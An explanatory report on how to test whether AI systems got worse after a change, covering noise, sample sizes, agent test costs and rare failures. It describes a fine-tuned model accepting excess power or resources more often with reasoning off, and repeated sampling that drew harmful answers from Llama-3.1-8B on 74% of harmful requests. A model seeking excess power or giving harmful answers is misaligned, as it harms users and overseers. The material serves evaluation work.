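Alarms based on a model's outputs are very poor at detecting missed cancers. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% at a prevalence of 0.8%, the share of women flagged would fall by only 0.08 percentage points. If a model screens 100 women a day and flags 13% of them, chance alone moves the daily figure by about 3.4 points. The model could also miss more cancers while flagging the same number of women, if it flagged more healthy women instead. Prediction alignment would make such a loss even harder to detect because it holds the recall rate steady.

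Staff can recover some of the missing information within weeks by counting the cancers that human readers find and the model doesn't flag. Cancers that both the readers and the model miss may take years to appear, and the service will then need to know which software version produced each image. Until then, the paired test is the main evidence about sensitivity, so a service should not accept a weaker test on the grounds that monitoring will catch any problem.

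### Language models that vary between runs

For language models, variation between runs like Kimi K2's makes the disagreement bound much weaker. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unchanged model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. On 9 of them, the model was right in one run and wrong in the other. The disagreement bound would therefore allow accuracy to move by more than 22 points, even though nothing had changed between the runs.

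Kaplan's solution is to run the old system twice on every prompt and the new one once. Another language model rates each answer from 1 to 7, and the new answer's score is its rating minus the average of the two old ratings. The two old runs should differ by zero on average, so any consistent difference between them reveals a fault in the test, and their spread measures the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.84 points, the margin of error is:

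1.96 × 0.84 / √(number of prompts)

This gives 0.11 points for 220 prompts and 0.05 for about 1,100. Kaplan decided beforehand that differences below 0.3 points didn't matter.

An average over all prompts can hide a large drop on some of them. Rounding a model's weights to three bits, an extreme form of what some hosts do to save memory, lowered performance by 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems but by 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. A developer therefore needs enough prompts for each kind of work. Kaplan estimates that 40 are usually enough for a margin of error of 0.3 points.

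Asking each question several times reduces the noise, but only up to a point. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller also warns against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier results. That would test a different configuration from the one in use. Related questions, such as translations of one problem, are not independent. In real tests, allowing for this made the margin of error up to three times as wide.

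Agents are more expensive to test because each run takes many steps. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates that detecting a ten-point drop in success takes about 100 runs of each task. With 50 tasks and $5 to $15 per run, one retest would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide, so that they don't count as passes.

Checking the results as they arrive can make many of these runs unnecessary. In Bhardwaj's experiments, a method that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough cut the number of runs by 78%. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), a method of this kind could tell 76% of pairs of models apart, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. The stopping rule has to account for the repeated checks, because someone who runs an ordinary test every day and stops at the first pass will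 eventually pass almost anything by luck.

### Rare and serious failures

Tests of safe behaviour are often too small to detect a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kaplan found that the smallest shift in a model's refusal rate that a set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many requests.

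The settings a retest covers matter as much as the number of questions. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and then tested whether it would decline offers of more power or resources than its task needed. With reasoning switched on, it declined about as often as a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, it declined 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan changed the model's training, not its interface, but many hosts let users shorten or switch off reasoning, so a retest should cover every setting in use.

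Sampling one answer per prompt is also a poor way to detect rare failures. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when given each request once, but when given each request 10,000 times, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that a new chat template or tool description might do so too.

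Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, and a new template doubles that rate. With the error rate and power used for the mammograms, detecting the change takes about 23,500 answers with each template. If the rate rises from 10% to 20%, about 200 answers with each are enough. A developer can learn more from the same number of answers by testing prompts that already often produce harmful answers with the old interface, but this test would miss a change that affects only ordinary prompts.

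Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of failures too rare to observe. They measure how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, track how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts increases, and extend that trend. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

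The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the system gets in use, so a forecast made with the old interface doesn't apply to a new one. Even with fresh measurements, a tenfold error may be too large for the most serious harms. In those cases, a developer can limit the damage, for example by requiring a person to approve each payment until the new interface has a longer record.
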